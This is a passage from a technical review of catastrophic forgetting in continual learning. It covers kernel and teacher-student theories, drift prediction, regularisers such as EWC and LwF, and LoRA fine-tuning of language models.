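Graldi and colleagues varied task similarity on Permuted MNIST and Split-TinyImageNet. On Permuted MNIST, they defined similarity as the share of pixels left in place, and shuffled the central square first. Because the digits are mostly in the centre, a nominal similarity of 0.5 leaves much less than half of the useful image intact. On Split-TinyImageNet, they varied the number of classes per task, reasoning that tasks with more classes overlap more.

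The paper's introduction says that the threshold and the best γ₀ increase as tasks become less similar, but its section on similarity says that they decrease. The plotted results on both benchmarks support the second claim. More similar tasks moved both values towards 1, so a network could learn more features before forgetting set in. The sentence in the introduction is probably a slip, because it is followed by the conclusion that laziness matters most when tasks differ greatly, which only makes sense if both values decrease as tasks become less similar.

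In the setting with the most classes per task, however, which had five tasks of 40 classes, forgetting first rose with γ₀ and then fell, and γ₀ = 1 gave the lowest final error. The features changed a lot during the first task, but above a certain γ₀, raising it further didn't make them change more during later tasks. Graldi and colleagues call this a pretraining effect, because the first task produces features that later tasks can reuse, and the network then trains almost lazily. Greater width also reduced forgetting in this setting, as it had for the pretrained models of Ramasesh and colleagues. With five tasks of two classes, there was no pretraining effect, and greater width didn't reduce forgetting.

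These experiments varied the size of the first task as well as its similarity to later ones. A task with 40 classes has 20 times as much data as one with two and, at ten epochs per task, gets 20 times as many training steps. The better features could come from this extra data and training, whether or not the first task's classes resembled the later ones.

### Small networks that learn features

*Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* had analysed forgetting with feature learning four years earlier, in nearly the opposite limit. It uses networks with a few hidden units and lets the input dimension D go to infinity. For each task, a fixed "teacher" network labels random Gaussian inputs. A "student" network learns from the first teacher and then from the second, with shared hidden weights and a separate head for each task. Every training step uses a new example, so there is no difference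 between training and test error.

In this limit, the test error depends only on the head weights and a few inner products, both among the student's hidden units and between those units and each teacher's. The inner products follow a closed set of differential equations, with time measured in training steps divided by D. The equations don't limit how far the weights can move, and at D = 10,000 they closely match simulations.

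The simplest case has one hidden unit in each teacher and two in the student, enough to represent both tasks. The cosine between the two teachers' hidden weights measures their similarity. Forgetting was worst at intermediate cosines:

- When the teachers were orthogonal, the student forgot nothing for a while and then lost some performance.
- When they were identical, it forgot quickly at first, probably because the new head started at random values and its errors disturbed the shared units. It then recovered most of the loss.

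The proposed explanation is that the student can dedicate one hidden unit to each teacher, which is easier when the teachers are orthogonal. In the kernel theory, forgetting also peaks at intermediate overlap when the targets agree, but only for a shared head. With the separate heads used here, a very wide lazy network would forget nothing.

When the teachers were similar, students learned the second task faster at first but then got stuck on a plateau, despite having a second unit. Only students trained on nearly orthogonal teachers escaped the plateau and learned the task fully.

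In the same work's simulations of wide networks, similarity between the teachers' output weights affected both forgetting and transfer, even though the student had a separate head for each task. When the sum of this similarity and the similarity between the hidden weights was held fixed, forgetting was worst with the two about equal.

*A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (Jarvis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) showed that the peak in forgetting at intermediate task similarity depends on whether the hidden units specialise, meaning that each one comes to match a particular teacher unit. Jarvis and colleagues explain specialisation by differences in how fast the units learn. In a linear network with two hidden units, one unit learns the whole task if it finishes before the other has properly started. A unit learns faster if its output weight starts much larger than its input weights,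 so uneven initial weights favour specialisation. Networks that specialised showed the peak and suffered less interference between very different tasks. In networks that didn't, forgetting changed steadily with similarity. Earlier work had attributed specialisation to the nonlinearity, but Jarvis and colleagues could make ReLU networks specialise and sigmoidal ones fail to by changing only the initial weights.

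Marchetta, Alessandroni and colleagues (2026), in *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning*, trained on the first task as before but used LoRA for the second, a fine-tuning method that freezes the hidden weights and learns a low-rank correction to them. Interference peaked at intermediate similarity when the hidden units had not specialised during the first task, whereas Jarvis and colleagues found no peak in that case. Both results may be right because the training methods differ, but specialisation can't be a general requirement for the peak.

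In the same unspecialised networks, LoRA caused less forgetting than training all the hidden weights but learned the second task more slowly. Raising the rank of the LoRA update improved learning only until the update could represent the new task, while forgetting kept growing with rank. Freezing the hidden units most involved in the first task sharply reduced forgetting and only slightly impaired learning of the second.

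### When the data grow with the network

Shan, Li and Sompolinsky (2025), in *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks*, treat learning a task as a random draw of weights instead of modelling training. The draw favours weights that fit the task, are small, and lie close to the weights from the previous task. Their main results take the limit in which the network fits every task exactly and the penalty on moving the weights is infinitely strong, so the weights move only as far as fitting the new task requires.

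For a shared head and a fixed dataset, letting the width go to infinity gives nearly the same predictions as the kernel recursion of Bennani and colleagues, even though the starting assumptions are different. Shan and colleagues add a simplified formula for the error on task A's training data after both tasks:

forgetting = 2 × (relevant-feature similarity − rule similarity).

Each task has a rule vector, the smallest output weights that solve that task by itself. Relevant-feature similarity measures how much of the rule vectors lies in the feature directions that the tasks share. Rule similarity measures how well the rule vectors agree in those directions.

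In the two-input example with c = 0.5, relevant-feature similarity is 0.156 whatever the labels. Rule similarity is 0.125 when the targets agree and −0.125 when they are opposed. The drift formula gives 0.0625 for agreeing targets and 0.5625 for opposed ones, exactly the squared drifts found earlier. The overlap between the inputs alone is the same in both cases, and in the experiments of Shan and colleagues it was almost unrelated to forgetting.

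In sequences of many tasks, the error on the first task rose quickly and levelled off when the tasks were similar, and rose slowly when they weren't. Greater depth reduced forgetting after two tasks, contrary to the results of Mirzadeh and colleagues and Graldi and colleagues. The difference probably comes from feature learning. In the theory of Shan and colleagues, the features are essentially random, and more layers make different tasks look less alike. In networks of finite width, more layers also make the features change more during training.

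With separate heads, Shan and colleagues let the number of examples per task, n, grow in proportion to the width m. They restrict the main analysis to two tasks and one hidden layer. The outcome then depends on the load, n/m, and on a measure of task similarity s, which is 1 for identical tasks, 0 for unrelated ones and negative for conflicting ones:

- When n/m is below 1, the new head can fit task B on top of the old features. The features stay fixed and nothing is forgotten, although B's test error becomes very large as the load approaches 1.
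- When n/m is between 1 and 1/s², the hidden weights must change, but they change only in ways that A's head doesn't detect. The network still forgets nothing, yet its test error on B diverges even though it fits B's training data.
- When n/m is above 1/s², the network learns B properly and forgets part of A.

If s is zero or negative, the third regime doesn't exist.

Shuffling 15% of the pixels in MNIST gives s = 0.56, so the boundary is at a load of about 3.2 examples per hidden unit. With 10,000 examples per task, a network with fewer than about 3,100 hidden units forgets some of A. Between about 3,100 and 10,000 units, it remembers A perfectly but fails on B. Measuring only forgetting makes wider networks look better and misses this failure.

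This trade-off is much harsher than the one Graldi and colleagues found, largely because the penalty is infinitely strong. With a weaker penalty, Shan and colleagues found an intermediate strength at which both tasks had reasonable test error and the hidden layer had useful features for both. That agrees with the finding that an intermediate amount of feature learning works best. Networks trained by gradient descent qualitatively reproduced the three regimes.

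### A lazy network as an ensemble

Benjamin, Pehle and Daruwalla (2024), in *Continual learning with the neural tangent ensemble*, reach the strongest conclusion in favour of lazy training, that a lazy network need not forget at all. They consider a classifier whose parameters have each moved by a small amount Δw_i from a starting point, and write z for the sum of the sizes of these movements. To first order, the classifier's output is a weighted average of many classifiers, one per parameter:

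p(y|x) ≈ Σ_i (|Δw_i|/z) p_i(y|x),

p_i(y|x) = p_0(y|x) · (1 + z · sign(Δw_i) · ∂ log p_0(y|x)/∂w_i).

Here p_0 is the network at the starting point. In the lazy regime the gradients don't change, so the individual classifiers, which Benjamin and colleagues call neural tangent experts, are fixed, and learning only adjusts their weights. Bayes' rule multiplies each expert's weight by the probability that expert assigned to the correct label. Since the order of multiplication doesn't matter, training on A and then B gives the same result as training on both together. Benjamin and colleagues also show that this update is almost the same as stochastic gradient descent on one example at a time.

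This seems to contradict the kernel theory, in which a lazy network with a shared head forgets and task order matters. The difference arises because the Bayesian update uses each example's loss gradient at the starting point, whereas gradient descent uses it at the current parameters. Even if the output gradients never change, the residuals do, so the loss gradients change too.

A simplified version of the two-input example shows the effect. Suppose each input moves the parameters once, in proportion to its initial residual, which is 1 at a and −1 at b. With c = 0.5, the outputs end at 0.5 and −0.5 in either order, compared with 0.25 and −1 for ordinary training on A and then B. The Bayesian-style update preserves more of task A, but learning b still lowers the output at a from 1 to 0.5. An update that doesn't depend on order removes the penalty for learning tasks in sequence, but not the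 interference between them, which would also occur in joint training under the same rule.

Benjamin and colleagues' experiments on Permuted MNIST support a weaker claim. Wider networks forgot less under ordinary gradient descent but not under Adam. The researchers interpret this as a sign that width helps only when the optimiser resembles a Bayesian update. They reject the common explanation that width makes the gradients of different tasks orthogonal, since their argument doesn't need orthogonality. The exact update, which uses gradients taken at the starting point, failed in finite networks once the real gradients had changed. A version that used current gradients worked and improved with width.

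They also found that any amount of momentum, which carries part of each update over to the next step, increased forgetting of the first task. When they reset the momentum between tasks, the relation between momentum and forgetting was no longer steady. A linearised network trained to convergence on squared error would reach the same solution with or without momentum, so the effect must have another cause, such as unfinished training, the cross-entropy loss or a kernel that changes during training.

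## Are predictions better when the kernel is measured on the trained network?

If a network learns features during task A, the kernel at initialisation no longer matches the network when training on task B begins. One remedy is to keep the drift formula but linearise the network around θ_A, its parameters after task A, and compute K_AB and K_BB from the gradients there. *Selective Amnesia* (2022) notes that earlier continual-learning theory expanded around the initial network, but that one can expand around any state the network passes through.

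A kernel measured at θ_A already includes the changes from task A, so the formula misses only the changes during task B. However, researchers must recompute the kernel for every trained network, and the improvement can be small. In the single-unit network, the error in the predicted drift fell only from 16% to 12%.

### When the kernel changes most

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs and tracked its kernel. They defined the distance between two kernel matrices as one minus the cosine between them, which ignores their size. This measure suits the study of forgetting because, when there is no penalty, multiplying the kernel by a constant doesn't change the predicted drift.

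The kernel changed fastest in the first two or three epochs, then slowed to a constant, nonzero speed. The same happened with a constant learning rate, so scheduled cuts in the learning rate don't explain the slowdown.

Fort and colleagues tested the kernel at each stage by training the real network up to some epoch, linearising it there, and continuing to train only the linear model. Switching after three or four epochs cut the error to a third or less of the initial kernel's. Switching after 30 to 90 epochs (15–45% of the run) matched the real network trained for all 200. These figures slightly overstate the linear model's performance, because the researchers stopped its training when its test error was lowest.

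They also continued training the real network from the same epochs at a very low learning rate. After the first few epochs, it did no better than the linear model, so the remaining gap between the linear model and ordinary training came from the large learning rate. This suggests that linearising around θ_A should work best when training on B takes small steps.

*Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) disputes that training has two distinct phases. The kernel's performance improves continuously through most of training when time and performance are both plotted on logarithmic scales. This improvement is still fastest early in training on a linear time scale, so both accounts support measuring the kernel late.

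These experiments involved a single task, and a new task may make the kernel change again. Residuals drive the kernel's change in both Huang and Yau's equation and the infinite-width equations of Graldi and colleagues. Once a network fits task A, its residuals are small and its kernel changes slowly, but when training on task B starts, the new residuals may be as large as B's targets. Doan and colleagues found that the kernel kept changing on the MNIST benchmarks but not on Split CIFAR-100.

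### Predicted and actual drift

Hidekel and Raviv tested the formula on five networks, using the kernel at θ_A. They measured the cosine between the predicted and actual drift, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction.

| Network | Benchmark | Parameters trained | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, a vision transformer | Split CIFAR-100 | Linear output layer | above 0.999999 |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | Split CIFAR-100 | Linear output layer | 0.99999 |
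| ResNet-18 | Split CIFAR-100 | Linear output layer | 0.994 |
| Small fully connected network | Split MNIST | All layers | above 0.99 |
| Convolutional network, about 200,000 parameters | Split CIFAR-10 | All layers | above 0.99 |

The Split CIFAR-100 tests can't show whether the kernel stays constant in real training, because they train only a linear output layer, and the formula is exact in that case. Hidekel and Raviv attribute the lower figure for ResNet-18 to training that had not fully converged.

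The two small networks are the real test. The paper doesn't make clear which of their layers kept training, but it reports that the eigenvectors of K_AA rotated as the networks learned later tasks, which can't happen if only a linear output layer is training.

A cosine above 0.99 means that the formula correctly predicted more than the main direction of the drift. On Split MNIST, 78% of the squared drift lay along one eigenvector, so a prediction that captured only that component would have a cosine of 0.88. But the cosine doesn't measure the size of the drift. In the single-unit example, where A has one input, the prediction is 12% too large, yet its cosine is exactly 1.

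In a rougher test of size, Hidekel and Raviv compared the norm of K_AB with the amount of forgetting across pairs of tasks. The rank correlation was 0.88 on Split MNIST but only 0.36 on CIFAR-10. They attribute the weaker result to convolutional networks being further from the lazy regime. The test itself could also be a cause, because the norm of K_AB leaves out K_BB and the residual, which the full formula includes.

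These tests show that the kernel of a small trained network can predict the direction of drift well. None of them compared the kernel at θ_A with the initial kernel on the same networks, so they don't show how much better the trained network's kernel predicts it.

The kernel measured after A also becomes outdated over a longer sequence. After four more tasks, the top eigenvectors of K_AA had rotated by an average of 26° on Split MNIST and 34° on Split CIFAR-10, and some directions had rotated by about 80°. In a simulation by Störk, the task features rotated at each step in a 60-dimensional space but always spanned only about four dimensions. A projection method that stored each task's directions and never updated them counted every rotated copy as new, until it had protected all 60 dimensions and could learn nothing more. A running estimate that gave less weight to old gradients kept 93%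 of the space free.

### Penalising drift in the top eigenvectors

Since a few eigenvectors of K_AA carried most of the squared drift on Split MNIST and Split CIFAR-10, Hidekel and Raviv built a regulariser that protects only the top ones. After each task, it saves the network's outputs f_ref on a small set of that task's inputs and the top k eigenvectors u_j of the kernel on those inputs. Training on later tasks then adds the penalty

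(μ/k) Σ_j (u_j · [f(θ) − f_ref])²

for each earlier task, where μ sets its strength. The outputs can drift freely in every other direction.

They compared it with several standard methods. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to each parameter according to its estimated importance to earlier tasks. Replay trains on stored examples, and DER++ is a version of replay that also matches stored outputs. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) uses distillation to penalise all changes from the old network's outputs. The table gives average final accuracy and forgetting, in percentage points, for five tasks with a shared head.

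| Method | Split MNIST accuracy | Split MNIST forgetting | Split CIFAR-10 accuracy | Split CIFAR-10 forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 19.7 | 99.6 | 17.5 | 85.8 |
| EWC | 19.8 | 99.5 | 18.7 | 88.7 |
| Replay | 56.7 | 53.3 | 21.5 | 82.7 |
| DER++ | 65.9 | 42.0 | 28.4 | 78.6 |
| LwF | 80.3 | 23.9 | 29.0 | 77.4 |
| Spectral regulariser | 77.9 | 11.3 | 32.0 | 51.6 |

The spectral regulariser forgot least on both benchmarks, but partly because it learned less. If forgetting is the average drop over the four earlier tasks, the table implies that average peak accuracy on Split CIFAR-10 was about 91% with LwF and 73% with the spectral regulariser. The spectral regulariser therefore reduced forgetting by 26 points compared with LwF but raised final accuracy by only 3 points.

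EWC failed even though it identified the right parameters. Its importance weights had a rank correlation of 0.996 with each parameter's influence on the top eigenvectors. But EWC penalises each parameter separately, whereas the outputs depend on combinations of parameters. Suppose an output's gradient with respect to each of two parameters is 1. Raising one parameter by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves the output unchanged, while raising both by 1 increases it by 2, yet EWC penalises the two changes equally. In a two-task test, EWC roughly halved the drift both within the span of the top eigenvectors and outside it, whereas the spectral regulariser removed almost all the drift within the span.

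The spectral regulariser's advantage over distillation depends on the set-up. With 20 saved inputs on Split MNIST, the spectral regulariser reached 71.8% accuracy and LwF reached 67.1%, but with 200 inputs LwF was ahead by 92.4% to 88.3%. On Split CIFAR-100 with a frozen ResNet-18, both reached about 40%. With separate heads on Split CIFAR-10, LwF reached 89.2%, EWC 88.4% and the spectral regulariser 86.3%.

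These results support the claim that drift is concentrated, but they don't test the formula for the drift. The regulariser uses K_AA and the network's actual outputs, but not K_AB or the residual on B, and LwF doesn't use a kernel.

### Deeper networks and the path from A to B

In a single-author preprint, Störk predicts the rise in A's loss from the parameter change δ that training on B actually produced. The predicted rise is half the mean squared first-order change that δ causes in the outputs on A's inputs. This is an easier problem than Hidekel and Raviv's, because they also have to work out δ from the kernel.

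With frozen features and a linear output layer, Störk's prediction matched the measured loss to machine precision across 160 pairs of tasks. With frozen random features on Split-Digits, a small benchmark of handwritten digits, the correlation between predicted and measured forgetting was 0.999. When all layers were trained together, the correlation was about 0.93–0.95 in shallow networks at moderate learning rates but only 0.2–0.4 in deeper ones. Like the cosine, the correlation stays the same if every prediction is too large or too small by the same factor.

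In the deeper networks, the predictions failed even when they used the exact final parameters. Some of this failure may come from Störk's predictor and not from changes in the kernel during training. For a network with one hidden layer, the predictor used only the features entering the output layer. If the deep-network tests did the same, they left out the effect of changes in the hidden weights, which a full neural tangent kernel includes.

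Störk restores the agreement by averaging the curvature of A's loss along the straight line from θ_A to θ_B:

rise in A's loss = ∇L_A(θ_A) · δ + ½ δᵀ H̄ δ, with H̄ = 2 ∫ (1 − s) ∇²L_A(θ_A + sδ) ds.

L_A is the loss on A, ∇²L_A is its matrix of second derivatives, and the integral runs from s = 0 to s = 1. With this correction, the correlation was 1.00 at every depth tested. This result was guaranteed because the equation is Taylor's theorem with its exact remainder, which holds for any twice-differentiable loss.

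In the single-unit network, training on B raises half the squared error on A by 0.089. The kernel at θ_A alone predicts a rise of 0.111. Using the actual parameter change with the gradient at θ_A gives 0.099, and averaging the curvature along the line gives 0.089 exactly.

The averaged formula explains forgetting but can't forecast it, because it needs θ_B, which is unknown until training on B has finished. By then, evaluating A's loss once at θ_B measures the forgetting directly. Störk's estimate takes 5 to 21 evaluations along the line, at most 1.4% of one task's training, but it shows that the fixed-curvature prediction fails because the curvature changes between θ_A and θ_B.

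### Fine-tuning language models

Fine-tuning a pretrained model is a promising case for linearisation, since the model may already do the new task fairly well and need only small changes. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) proved a version of this in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They assume that the pretrained model's errors on the new task, before any fine-tuning, shrink to zero as its width goes to infinity. Under this assumption, fine-tuning behaves like kernel regression, even though the starting weights aren't random.

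"A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning" tested the language model RoBERTa-base on 14 text classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class, using the kernel at the pretrained weights. On 12 tasks, kernel regression did about as well as fine-tuning. On the sentiment task SST-2 with 64 examples per class, it scored 89.2% and fine-tuning scored 89.7%. On eight of the 12, fine-tuning itself also resembled kernel training, but the criteria were loose. The linearised model had to recover at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the kernel's entries could change by an average of up to twice their size.

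How closely the kernel matched fine-tuning depended on the wording of the task. Malladi and colleagues used prompts to turn most tasks into filling in a missing word, which resembles the pretraining task. On some tasks, removing the prompt widened the kernel's gap behind fine-tuning from 3 points to as much as 16. On TREC, which asks for the type of a question, the prompt was just a colon, and with 16 examples per class the kernel scored 56% and fine-tuning 80%.

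Malladi and colleagues also analysed LoRA, which adds to each weight matrix a low-rank correction, the product of two thin matrices. One starts random and the other at zero, so at first only the one that starts at zero has a non-zero gradient. That gradient is a random projection of the full matrix's gradient. If the rank is high enough, random projections roughly preserve inner products, so LoRA has nearly the same kernel as full fine-tuning.

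By the same argument, the two methods should have nearly the same K_AB and cause the same drift on earlier tasks. But in the simulations of Marchetta and colleagues, LoRA forgot less than training all the hidden weights, and it forgot more as its rank increased. Either the ranks were too low for the approximation to hold or the networks had left the kernel regime.

Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, tried to keep fine-tuning close to linear by penalising the distance from the pretrained weights. This is the penalty λ in the drift formula, and they prove that it also bounds the gap between the real model and its linearised version. With LoRA on RoBERTa, a penalty of 10 reduced the gap from 1.47 to 1.12 on the grammar task CoLA and from 2.79 to 2.30 on SST-2, with almost no loss of accuracy. A penalty of 50 reduced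 the gap further but lowered accuracy on CoLA by 5 points. On SST-2, the gap was larger with penalties of 2 or less than with no penalty, so a weak penalty doesn't reliably make training more linear.

There is less evidence on larger models. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026), which analyzes training through a single token position, reports a check on LLaMA-3-8B that supports treating the model's kernel as nearly constant.

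All these studies measure how well the kernel describes learning the new task, which depends on K_BB and on the kernel between B's training and test examples. They don't test K_AB, which determines forgetting.

*Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) comes closer. It fine-tuned language models on questions they had answered wrongly and checked which of their previously correct answers they lost. Forgetting was concentrated among the questions whose loss gradients pointed most strongly against those of the new facts. The kernel account predicts this, because the inner product of two loss gradients is K_AB weighted by the residuals on both tasks, and forgetting begins to rise when that product is negative. But the paper ranks examples by risk and doesn't forecast how much the model will forget. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) extends the theory to generated text by replacing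 the kernel between examples with a kernel between tokens.

Su and Zhang's *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?* (2026) has the most direct test on forgetting. They used LoRA to teach models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters one set of invented facts, then a second. For each of 64 protected facts, they tracked the margin, which is the gap in log-probability between the right answer and the most likely wrong one. A fact counts as forgotten if its margin falls below zero.

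Su and Zhang trained once on the second set as a reference run. They then replayed the run many times, each time making a small parameter change in one of eight gradient directions, and recorded how each margin responded. The linear model built from these responses predicted the effect of new small changes with a correlation of 0.974–0.998, but all five of their preregistered predictions of forgetting based on it failed. In the smallest model, forgetting one fact took a parameter change about 18 times larger than any on which they had validated the linear model.

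This linear model had an advantage over a kernel measured at θ_A because it was updated as the network trained on B. Its high correlation shows that a linear model can be very accurate for small changes and still fail to predict forgetting, which happens after large changes.

Su and Zhang could still identify some facts as safe. For each fact, they estimated how far changes in the response coefficients during the run could shift the margin. For 31% of the facts, this shift was smaller than the margin's distance from a boundary near zero, and the models forgot none of them in 44,976 checks. Most of the other facts also survived, so the test is conservative. Under the Adam optimiser, the responses stopped being linear after about ten steps, so the results apply only to stochastic gradient descent.

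### The cost of the kernel

At infinite width, a Split MNIST task with 12,000 images needs one K_BB matrix with 12,000 rows for all outputs. In a trained network of finite width the outputs interact, so ten outputs give a matrix with 120,000 rows that takes up about 58 gigabytes. Language models have an output for every token in the vocabulary, which makes the full matrix impractical for all but tiny datasets.

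If only a linear output layer trains, one block of feature inner products is enough, and the cost is modest. In other cases, researchers usually reduce it in one of three ways:

- **Fewer examples.** Sampling A's inputs is harmless, because the formula gives the drift at each one separately. Sampling B's examples changes the answer, because the formula then predicts the effect of training on the smaller set. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues computed kernels on 32 examples in 33 to 245 seconds, while fine-tuning took from 187 seconds to almost 13 hours. They used these kernels to compare tasks and choose layers, for which a sample may be enough.
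- **Fewer or compressed gradients.** The kernel is a sum over layers, so it is possible to include only the layers that train or to add up one layer at a time without storing the full gradients. Random projections shorten the gradients further. The resulting errors matter most along the small eigenvalues of K_BB.
- **Training the linearised network directly.** Fort and colleagues did this, and it avoids building the matrix at all. Each step costs somewhat more than an ordinary training step, so the forecast takes about as long as training on B.

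Training a copy of the network on B and running it on saved inputs from A gives the actual drift, often with less compute than measuring the kernel. Su and Zhang's measurements took a median compute equal to 38 training runs of 40 steps each, or 68 runs of 80 steps. Showing with 95% confidence that the chance of losing a fact is below 5% takes 59 simulated runs without forgetting. The kernel is more efficient for comparing many possible labellings of the same inputs, because a single factorisation of K_BB can be used for all of them.
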